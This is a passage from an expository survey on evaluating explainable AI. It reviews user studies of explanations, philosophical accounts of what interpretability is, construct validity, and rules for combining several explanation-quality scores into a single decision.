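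Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%. An explanation that compares each input with a typical case raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from a baseline of 63%. Both results need some caution because the paper reports 20 overlapping comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance.

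Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table gives the results for the census data.

| Explanation | Average rating | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.4 | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| All four other kinds combined | 5.1 | +0.3 (± 10.3) |
| Anchor: a rule under which the prediction very probably stays the same | 5.0 | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
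| Decision boundary: step-by-step edits that reverse the prediction | 4.6 | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Prototype: the most similar typical case | 4.2 | +1.7 (± 10.1) |

The combined explanation got the second-highest rating but gave almost no measurable help. Across individual answers in the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes a modest benefit, so Hase and Bansal don't claim that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

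An explanation can be correct and still not help people predict a model's output. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The sentence was then edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary" and change two other words. Anchor's rule only described what happens while "bittersweet" is present, so participants couldn't use it to predict the effect of removing the word. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the same way, since sufficiency tests keeping only the cited words and comprehensiveness tests removing them.

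### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Predicting a model's output is rarely the final goal. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also use it better. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients (a "clear" model) or didn't (a "black box"). The researchers chose apartments and models for which almost all the predictions were identical in every condition, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

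In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 people estimated the prices without a model.

- *Predicting the model:* People who saw the clear model with two features came closest to its predictions. Those who saw the clear model with eight features did worst, worse even than people with a black box.
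- *Following the model:* On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its predictions. Those with the clear two-feature model stayed no closer to it than those with the eight-feature black box.
- *Catching a mistake:* The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't.

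The last result is surprising because anyone who read the coefficients could have seen why the price was too high. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same pattern.

In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they knew about the model and could then revise it. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

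where u₁ is the person's initial estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box again had about the same influence. But people who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments themselves.

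That suggested that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and for them the clear model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

People's stated confidence in a model was also a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

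These results complicate the case for inherently interpretable models but don't refute it. Rudin argues for such models mainly on the grounds of faithfulness, and a linear model with visible coefficients is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. But a faithful explanation didn't guarantee better decisions, at least for lay people making quick estimates.

### Preferring one explanation and doing better with another

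*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four photographs of similar meals or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

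In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the realistic task, another 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanations. Each person who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Similar meals (58% of people) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
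| Accuracy with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People preferred different explanations in the two tasks, so a researcher who ran only the simplified one would have recommended the explanation that people liked less in the realistic one. In the realistic task, people also preferred the explanation that left them worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. The difference barely showed in overall accuracy because the AI was right three-quarters of the time. People averaged about 74% with one explanation and 73% with the other. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same success rates on its right and wrong answers would have given averages of about 71% and 65%.

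Explanations helped on average. People who decided without AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 74% for those who also saw explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort caused the reversal. People predicting the AI had to study its explanations and preferred the kind that took less thought. People making their own decision could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up study, 11 people made the decision while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely. The study is too small to establish this, but it suggests that how researchers observe people can change which explanation seems better.

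### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether expertise in building models protects people from these errors. They planted common faults in census data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predicted income jump at that age. Each of 11 data scientists then examined the data and a model with one of two popular tools. One tool draws a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves are the model itself. The other, SHAP, is a feature-attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

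On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw manipulated charts that swapped the names of the most and least important features. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants thought it was ready. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than users of SHAP.

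### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rely heavily on what users report. Of the 90 studies selected for the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many questions such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and a few behavioural measures, including one that tracks how people's reliance on an AI changes as it makes errors.

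*MetaExplainer* (2025) shows that a favourable rating may establish little. More than 90% of its 20 participants responded positively on trust and curiosity, but its results table counts "neutral" as positive. Some participants hesitated to use the system for decisions because they had doubts about how it worked.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people reported better understanding and more trust when a language model explained charts about an AI's decisions. Each one-point improvement in perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust. Both ratings are the same people's opinions, so they don't show that anyone understood the AI better, and a generally favourable attitude could have raised both.

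Even self-reported measures don't always rise together. *Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests that written explanations may have helped users understand an AI's decisions, but those users didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate (p = 0.272).

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and joint performance with an AI, which they attributed mainly to differences in method. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and also found little standardization or validation. Many of these studies evaluated a whole system without testing its explanations separately.

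Poor methods probably explain only some of the inconsistency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured several outcomes for the same people under controlled conditions, and the outcomes still diverged. Researchers therefore can't assume that a gain in trust, or even in simulatability, will lead to better decisions. It's unclear how often the outcomes diverge in real use, since the experiments mostly involved students, online workers and short tasks.

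### Language models in place of people

Some researchers replace the people in a simulation test with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs, with and without explanations, and uses the improvement to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. To justify this, it cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human evaluations.

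*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. A capable model might, for instance, work out the likely output from the input alone. Hase and Bansal guarded against a similar shortcut in people by including as many wrong predictions as right ones. Chen's finding that a rule could outscore language models without using the description of a feature raises the same concern. Even a good automated simulator wouldn't be overloaded by eight coefficients the way a person might be.

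### Who should judge an explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep people's opinions out of tests of faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge whether the explanation matches its reasoning. They also exclude users' performance, and support this with a hypothetical example.

In one example, a system explains a text classifier's answers with a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Someone who always accepts its answer also gets 80 right, but someone who finds highlighted punctuation unconvincing, and reverses the answer whenever they see it, gets all 100. The heatmap is very useful to that person, even though it doesn't show which words mattered to the classifier.

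A real system couldn't detect when its classifier was wrong. But a heatmap that looked tidier when the classifier was more confident could have a similar, weaker effect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. The meal experiment comes close to a real example. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI, so the explanations didn't describe a trained model's reasoning, yet one kind helped people catch more errors than the other.

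Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers make the opposite mistake by improving automated scores without checking whether the scores matter to anyone. They say this produces metrics that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". One of their examples is a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with diagnosis or choice of treatment. Another is a faithful explanation that someone could act on only by changing their age.

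Moshkovitz and colleagues propose *task-grounded objective evaluation*, in which researchers treat each metric's usefulness for a particular task as a hypothesis to test. For example, to test whether stability matters to loan officers, a researcher could measure the stability of several explanation methods, have officers use each one to look for a model's errors, and check whether the officers did better with the more stable methods. If they did, measuring stability could be a cheaper substitute for some later tests with people on that task, though Moshkovitz and colleagues don't think it could replace such tests entirely.

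The two positions are largely compatible. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that measuring usefulness matters for some purposes and object only to treating it as evidence of faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. They too want to measure how well people perform, not whether people find an explanation plausible or faithful. They make an exception to the need for faithfulness when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. The invented heatmap fits that exception because it works as a warning signal even though it doesn't accurately show the classifier's reasons.

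Researchers can misjudge whether a metric measures faithfulness if they test it against people's performance on a task. A good faithfulness metric would give the invented heatmap a low score, even though people using the heatmap would do very well. The researchers could fairly conclude that the metric doesn't predict how well people decide which answers to accept, but not that it measures faithfulness badly.

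The same heatmap would be useless if auditors had to distinguish credit models trained to rely on postcode from models trained to ignore it. Highlighting random facts wouldn't help them, so good performance on this task would be some evidence of faithfulness. Poor performance would be harder to interpret, because people can misread a faithful explanation. For example, the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38 was looking at the additive model's own curve.

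## Is there one concept behind the dimensions?

An explanation can be faithful but unstable, or please people without helping them. Researchers who agree on all findings of this kind can still disagree about what interpretability is. It might be one quality with several parts, several qualities that share a name, or something that exists only relative to a person with a purpose. The answer affects what an evaluator should report.

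### One quality with several parts

Nauta and colleagues treat the twelve Co-12 properties as parts of one thing, the quality of an explanation. On this view, a lender's refusal letter would get a separate score for each property, much as a check-up gives a patient separate results for eyesight and lung capacity. A patient can have good eyesight and bad lungs without "health" having two meanings, because both affect how healthy the patient is. Each Co-12 property likewise affects how good the letter is.

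However, a list doesn't show what its items have in common. Nauta and colleagues compiled the Co-12 list from earlier papers, so if those papers used "interpretability" for different things, the list may mix them too. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, find that researchers use similar labels for properties of explanations, of whole systems and of institutions. In their own vocabulary, they list interpretability alongside faithfulness, complexity, confidence and controllability. The Co-12 list treats versions of those four as parts of explanation quality, so the two groups disagree about what is the whole and what is a part.

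Zhang and colleagues propose arranging the properties by dependence, arguing that trust and accountability rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. For example, a regulator can hardly hold a lender accountable for its refusals if the refusal letters give debts as the reason but the model used postcodes. This gives a better reason for grouping the properties than a list does, because it shows how they are related. But the links come from the researchers' reading of the literature, and some hold only under a particular definition. People in earlier experiments trusted models on the basis of misleading charts, so the feeling of trust doesn't depend on faithfulness, although justified trust may.

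### Several ideas under one word

Lipton argues that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept", partly because people want it for different reasons. They may want to trust a model, find clues about causes in the world, check that the model will work in new conditions, get useful information for a decision, or make sure decisions are fair.

An explanation that serves one of these aims can fail another. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who could read the model would see exactly how asthma changed its prediction, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that asthma itself lowers the risk. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less of the care that had kept them alive.

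Human decisions can be given post-hoc explanations but aren't transparent, and Lipton takes this as evidence that two popular notions of interpretability conflict. But both notions could still belong to one concept, just as a runner can be fit in one respect and unfit in another. Lipton also connects the different motives for interpretability by arguing that people ask for it when accuracy on test data leaves out something that matters in use. This connection is loose, because accuracy also leaves out speed, and nobody calls a model interpretable because it is fast.

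If Lipton is right, evaluators should name each property separately, reporting that a loan officer can simulate a model or that its features have intuitive meanings, instead of calling it "interpretable". Gambhir and colleagues similarly separate two properties. Their "interpretability" depends mainly on a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. Their "explainability" concerns the fit with existing scientific knowledge, so the wrong value would matter. They describe the two as correlated, so properties with separate names may still be closely related.

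### A relation between a model, a person and a purpose

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, use “intelligibility” as a general term for this family of properties. They argue that it matters only because it helps people reach their goals, and that different goals require different kinds, so it isn't a property of the model alone. The table applies their three kinds to a lender.

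| Group | Goal | Kind of intelligibility | What someone in the group needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Build or change the system | Causal-process | How the network was trained and which parts of it respond to debt |
| Users | Use the system for a task | Function-based | What a credit score means and for which applicants it is reliable |
| Affectees | Pursue their own lives, which the system affects | Difference-making | Which changes to an application would change the decision |

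A person's group depends on her goal, whatever her job. For example, an applicant who wants to understand how the model works internally belongs in the engineers' group.

Zhou and Danks use the formula x² − y² to distinguish the kinds. Someone who knows that a system computes this formula knows how every change in x or y affects the output, but not how the system calculates it. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another might multiply (x + y) by (x − y). For x = 3 and y = 2, both return 5. A person affected by the system has no reason to care which program is running, but an engineer who has to repair it does.

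Zhou and Danks also answer the argument that interpretability is a luxury. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the most accurate interpretable model can't be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. On this argument, requiring interpretability can lower accuracy but never raise it. Zhou and Danks reply that this treats accuracy as the only goal. The most accurate model may not be the best one for someone who needs to contest a decision or repair a system.

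They considered and rejected a single notion with blanks to fill in, such as the person's background knowledge. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, defend such a notion. They define a model or prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for the purpose at issue in the conversation. Anyone who claims that a system is explainable therefore has to say who will explain it, to whom, and for what purpose.

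Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. Its predictions were correct for 88% of patients in a separate test. Its developers claimed "good interpretability" because it could reassure doctors and scientists about the significance of different predictors. That claim applies to a specific audience and purpose. A family deciding whether to withdraw life support needs to judge how likely the model is to be wrong about one patient, and a ranking of predictors doesn't provide that. The model could therefore be explainable to the scientists and not to the family without contradiction.

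This doesn't make explainability a matter of personal taste. In another of their examples, Mo has a broken fridge and says that Jill understands it. He is right only if Jill can repair it, whether or not she wants to. Zhou and Danks likewise distinguish between what a system enables people to understand and whether it merely seems intelligible.

Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heatmap poses a harder problem. It misrepresents a text classifier's reasons but shows users which of its answers to reject. If the purpose of the explanation is to help users decide which answers to reject, Nyrup and Robinson's definition seems to count the heatmap as a good explanation. They could reply that the heatmap conveys true information about the classifier's reliability, and that it would fail for other purposes, such as looking for bias. This reply is consistent, but it makes faithfulness to the model's reasoning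 optional, so anyone who thinks explanations must describe the real reasons will reject the definition.

Under the relational view, an evaluator has to specify a user and a task for every score, and the same explanation can deserve opposite scores for different users. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit while keeping their spending the same, which makes them no more likely to repay. A letter that tells applicants how the ratio works helps them, but it may make it harder for the lender to judge who will repay.

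According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, the 2026 paper *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* revises the account using research on AI literacy and human-computer interaction. Its focus on interactive explanations suggests testing the whole exchange between a person and a system, not only a single message.

### Something done to an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, separate explanation from understanding. They argue that every neural network already has an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification of an image can be deduced from the numbers that represent the image, the network's weights, and the rule that the most probable category becomes the output. They argue that this deduction explains the classification even though nobody could take in all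 of it, because a long deduction explains its conclusion just as a short one does.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|. A user interested only in positive numbers can replace |x| with x, which is simpler and gives the right output for all of them. It fails for −1, where the network outputs 1. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation because it explains only some of the outputs that the original explanation covered. Other interpretations, such as surrogates, cover the same outputs as the original, but only approximately.

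The best argument for this view is that it identifies what people lose when networks grow. Additional layers make the explanation harder to understand, but they don't remove it. Erasmus and colleagues think that researchers who describe a trade-off between accuracy and explainability are describing one between accuracy and understanding.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) object that this distinction is "rather stipulative". Researchers who try to make a model interpretable usually want to understand the model, not to simplify an explanation they already have. The effort researchers put into explainability also suggests that networks don't have it automatically. Surrogates fit Erasmus and colleagues' account quite well, but the objection is fair for methods that look for something nobody has yet described, such as features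 inside a language model. The account also reverses Gambhir and colleagues' order, in which people interpret a model first and explain it afterwards.

An evaluator who accepts the account should compare two explanations and report how much easier the new one is for a particular reader, and what it gets wrong or leaves out. A size or satisfaction score for the new explanation alone would cover only half of this comparison.

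Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat interpretability and explainability as the same and to define both through understanding. They suggest what philosophers call *objectual* understanding, which means understanding a subject as a whole and not only why one thing happened. Someone who understands a city this way knows its streets, history and politics, and two residents can each know different parts well. Interpretability would then have many aspects because people can ask many kinds of questions about a model. Beisbart and Räz accept that philosophers may never combine the answers into one account.

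They also use the different aspects to separate the subjective from the objective. People differ in which aspects they care about, but whether an explanation provides a given aspect is a matter of fact. An evaluator could therefore publish the same scores for everyone and let each reader decide which ones matter.

Their account bears on Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. If a true explanation of a large network is too complicated to use and a simple one is false, it is unclear how either could help. Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanations must be true but that understanding can rest on simplified models. A surrogate tree that matches 98% of a lender's decisions would then not strictly explain the lender's network, but it could still help an auditor understand the network if she knew that the tree was a simplification and where it failed. They acknowledge that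 this is controversial, since some philosophers hold that understanding is the same as knowing an explanation.

### Replacing the concept with its aims

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether researchers need the concept at all. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that people want interpretability in order to justify using a model, to deal with bias and discrimination, or to combine a model's output with human judgement. Researchers can describe all of these aims without the word "interpretability", so she concludes that they should pursue the aims directly. Erasmus and colleagues add that she sees a danger in trying to define the term, because the search for a definition makes greater transparency look like the only solution to problems that may have others.

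Nyrup and Robinson describe a project that gives her some support. Its developers built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that they could build trust through how they organized their teams, for example by involving the people who would use it. The clinicians didn't need the model to interpret the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. A team that had set out to maximize interpretability might have spent its time on explanations the clinicians didn't need.

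Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also starts from aims. He argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes, which are ensuring that a model works beyond the data it learned from and helping clinicians make good decisions with models. He compares post-hoc explanation with two alternatives, inherently interpretable models and reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a method because it has a good record. Interpretability is still an option, but it has to be weighed against other ways of achieving the same purpose.

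Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick, because understanding may be valuable for its own sake and may also be a useful all-purpose means, like money. People have good reason to want money even if they can name everything they want to buy without mentioning it. The comparison works best for faults that nobody has foreseen. The developers of the husky classifier could have tested it directly on wolves without snow, but only if they had thought of snow, and an explanation can suggest which test to run. This is a good reason to produce explanations, though not necessarily to score their interpretability. Krishnan could accept it and still say that an evaluator should count the faults that people find.

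The aims can also be as hard to define as interpretability. Suppose a lender drops interpretability and tests for fairness. One definition, predictive parity, requires that approved applicants from each group repay at the same rate. Another, equalized odds, requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and likewise for applicants who would default. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that these definitions are incompatible. In practice, an imperfect model can't meet both when the groups repay at different rates. Testing for the aim directly avoids arguments about the word "interpretability", but the evaluator still has to decide what to measure.

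### When measurements disagree

An experiment in which two metrics of interpretability rank explanations differently does not prove that there is more than one concept. The metrics may measure different concepts, but one of them may instead be faulty, just as two bathroom scales can disagree about the same person because one is broken. The metrics may also measure different parts of one concept. A tape measure and a working set of scales can disagree about which of two children is bigger, because size includes both height and weight.

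Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and anxiety, which they can't observe directly. They call such a property a construct, and ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply this idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. A developer who wants to measure someone's risk of reoffending has to infer it from things she can record, such as arrests, and the assumptions behind the inference may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that disputes over how to measure fairness are often disputes over what fairness is. Conflicts between faithfulness metrics look similar, since Shanklin and colleagues trace many of them to an unspecified claim rather than to calculation errors.

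In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a check that is now standard. A researcher measures at least two properties, each in at least two ways, and compares the correlations. Suppose she scores many attribution methods for faithfulness and stability, measuring each property once by covering parts of images with grey patches and once by blurring them. The table gives invented correlations for three possible outcomes.

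| Scores compared | One property behind everything | Two distinct properties | Mostly an effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same property, different filler | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Different property, same filler | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Different property, different filler | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If two properties are distinct, different measures of the same property should correlate strongly, and measures of different properties should correlate weakly. In the last column, the scores depend mainly on how the researcher altered the images and only slightly on either property. A single correlation can't distinguish these cases. For instance, the correlation of 0.45 between rankings from two measures of faithfulness is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly each correlates with measures of other properties.

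Even a complete table would test only whether the scores have a common source, which some concepts don't need. Social scientists often combine income, education and occupation into socioeconomic status, though the three don't have to rise and fall together. Losing a job lowers a person's income and leaves their education unchanged, but that doesn't make socioeconomic status two concepts. If explanation quality is like this, a low correlation between correctness and compactness is no evidence against Nauta and colleagues. It would count against them only if they claimed that one underlying quality produces all twelve scores.

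High correlations wouldn't refute Lipton either, since they depend on which models a researcher studies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Two metrics may likewise agree on the models studied so far but differ on another.

The same paper shows how measurements can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose researchers can predict from a language model's internal activity whether it will refuse a request. That establishes a correlation, but they need a different experiment, an intervention, to test whether changing the activity would change the refusals. If the prediction succeeds and the intervention fails, "this activity represents refusal" may be true in one sense and false in the other. Readers can't tell whether the results conflict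 until the researchers say which question they asked.

Task-grounded evaluation, which checks whether a metric predicts success at a task, can better test the relational view. Researchers could run it with loan officers looking for errors, applicants deciding what to change and auditors looking for discrimination. If the same combination of properties predicted success in all three tasks, a general score for explanation quality would be useful, whatever philosophers decided about the concept. If stability helped the applicants but not the auditors, evaluators would have good reason to report scores by user and task, as Nyrup and Robinson's definition requires.

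## How can several scores support one decision?

Many decisions about explanations have only two outcomes, even if scores for different users and tasks should be kept separate. A conference accepts a paper or rejects it. A lender deploys an explanation method or looks for another, and a regulator accepts a refusal letter or objects to it. Someone who refuses to call a model "interpretable" without qualification still has to make these decisions. The verdict "good enough for this use" differs from the label "interpretable" because other people can inspect the scores and the rule that produced the verdict.

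### Which properties have to conflict?

Nauta and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect one method to do well on all twelve Co-12 properties. They suggest that completeness and compactness may be "diametrical opposites", and that coherence can contradict correctness.

When the model and the way of describing it are fixed, the conflict between completeness and compactness is logically unavoidable. If a refusal depends on ten facts and the letter lists facts one by one, a letter with two reasons leaves out eight. The lender may be able to remove the conflict by changing the model or the vocabulary. The one-line rule from earlier is both short and complete, and the phrase "debts above 30% of income" replaces two separate figures.

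An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. If a model relies on debts, a letter that gives debts as the reason is both. The two properties conflict only when a model reasons in a way that people don't expect. The husky classifier reasoned this way, so no heatmap could be faithful to it and also look like a sensible way to recognize a wolf.

A short letter to the applicant can be an acceptable compromise if it states that it gives only the main reasons. Giving up faithfulness for plausibility is harder to defend, because it can hide a fault in the model. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unethical to optimize an explanation to hide undesirable attributes. They also describe Herman's two-step proposal, in which a developer first makes the explanation as correct and complete as possible, then adapts it to its readers. An evaluator can then measure how much correctness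 the explanation lost in the second step.

Nauta and colleagues accept any trade-off that has a sufficient justification. They leave open what would count as sufficient.

### Combining the scores

The three-feature loan model from earlier shows how much the result can depend on the rule for combining scores. The model gives credit for having a guarantor (a) and for having both a good income (b) and a steady job (c), but not for having only one of the latter two. An expert expected the guarantor to be the reason for the applicant's high score. Lower scores are better for sufficiency and size, so an evaluator must reverse those scores before averaging.

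| Features named | 1 − sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with {a} | 1 − size/3 | Mean of all four | Mean of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.667 | **0.617** | 0.4 |
| {b} | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.342 | 0.35 |
| {b, c} | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.6 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.533 | **0.9** |

The mean of all four measures selects {a}, at (0.5 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.667)/4 = 0.617. The mean of the first two selects {a, b, c}, at (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

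Suppose the evaluator instead sets thresholds of at most 0.4 for sufficiency, at least 0.5 for comprehensiveness and at most two features. {a} fails on sufficiency (0.5) and comprehensiveness (0.3), {b} fails on sufficiency (0.8), and {a, b, c} has too many features. Only {b, c} passes, with sufficiency of 0.3, comprehensiveness of 0.5 and two features. The sets missing from the table, {c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, wouldn't be chosen under any of these rules.

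With equal weights, the expert's expectation decides which explanation wins, even though the weighting looks neutral. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, {a} wins whenever overlap has more than a seventh of the total, and {a, b, c} wins whenever it has less. This would be a serious problem for someone checking whether the model reasons as the expert thinks it should, because she would be testing the expert's belief with an explanation chosen partly for matching it.

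The mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness leaves the expert out, but it favours an explanation that lists everything. Thresholds prevent a good score on one measure from making up for a bad score on another, but the result depends on where the evaluator sets them. If she relaxes the sufficiency limit to 0.5, {a, b} and {a, c} also pass, and she needs another rule to choose among three explanations. If she tightens it to 0.2, no explanation passes.

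She can't avoid the problem by discarding explanations that are worse on every measure, because each one in the table beats each of the others on at least one. The scores alone therefore don't determine a winner, and the rule needs its own justification. The explanation's intended use can provide some of that justification. If a letter has room for only two reasons, that justifies a limit of two features, but a sufficiency limit of 0.4 would still need an argument. An engineer who wants to know everything the model responds to has no reason to limit the explanation's size. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly suggest prioritizing robustness in a regulatory audit and computing speed in interactive debugging.

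### Profiles, minimum standards and a checklist

An evaluator can also publish the scores without combining them. Nauta and colleagues propose a radar chart, which plots each property on its own axis, or a set of consumer labels. Either format would show at once that {a} has a high average because of overlap.

Radar charts can mislead people who compare the areas of the shapes. On a chart with four axes, {a, b, c} covers an area of 0.53 if the axes follow the order of the table, but 0.30 if overlap and comprehensiveness swap places, even though the scores are the same. A profile also leaves the decision to its readers, which suits an auditor better than an applicant who has just received a refusal.

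Nauta and colleagues also want explanation methods to meet minimum standards eventually, as predictive models do, but don't propose any numbers. A lender could combine minimum standards with profiles by rejecting every method that falls below a minimum for faithfulness, then comparing the profiles of the rest. This protects the property that matters most without forcing all the other differences onto a single scale.

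For research papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist with five points:

| Point | What a paper should provide | What they count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise aim, based on the intended use and users | A circular or undefined goal |
| Falsifiable claims | Claims that some experiment could refute | Claims treated as axioms, without evidence |
| Faithfulness | A test that fits the stated aim | A visualization offered as validation |
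| Application | A concrete use in the real world | A vague claim such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with people in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics |

If a test with people isn't possible, they accept a validated task-grounded evaluation. They give counterfactual explanations as an example of a good definition, because these aim to find the smallest feasible change to an input that would alter the prediction. Their bad example is a promise to extract "human-understandable concepts" without saying what a concept is.

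The five points are yes-or-no questions about the research, not the explanation. A paper could meet all five and still report that its method is unfaithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues say earlier work shows that each point is achievable, though perhaps no single paper meets them all. They don't say how many a paper needs to meet. A strict reviewer would reject most current work, since so few papers in their survey claimed a user study. The checklist is more useful for identifying what a paper lacks than for setting a pass mark. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want reviewers to count careful problem definitions and evaluation designs as contributions in their own right, which would give researchers a reason to work on them.

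### Methods tuned to a metric

Once a score affects publication or deployment, developers have a reason to raise it directly. Nauta and colleagues welcome this in principle. They think the most promising direction for the field is to build measures of explanation quality into training, so that developers can optimize a model for both accuracy and interpretability. They report that existing attempts usually cover only one or two of the Co-12 properties.

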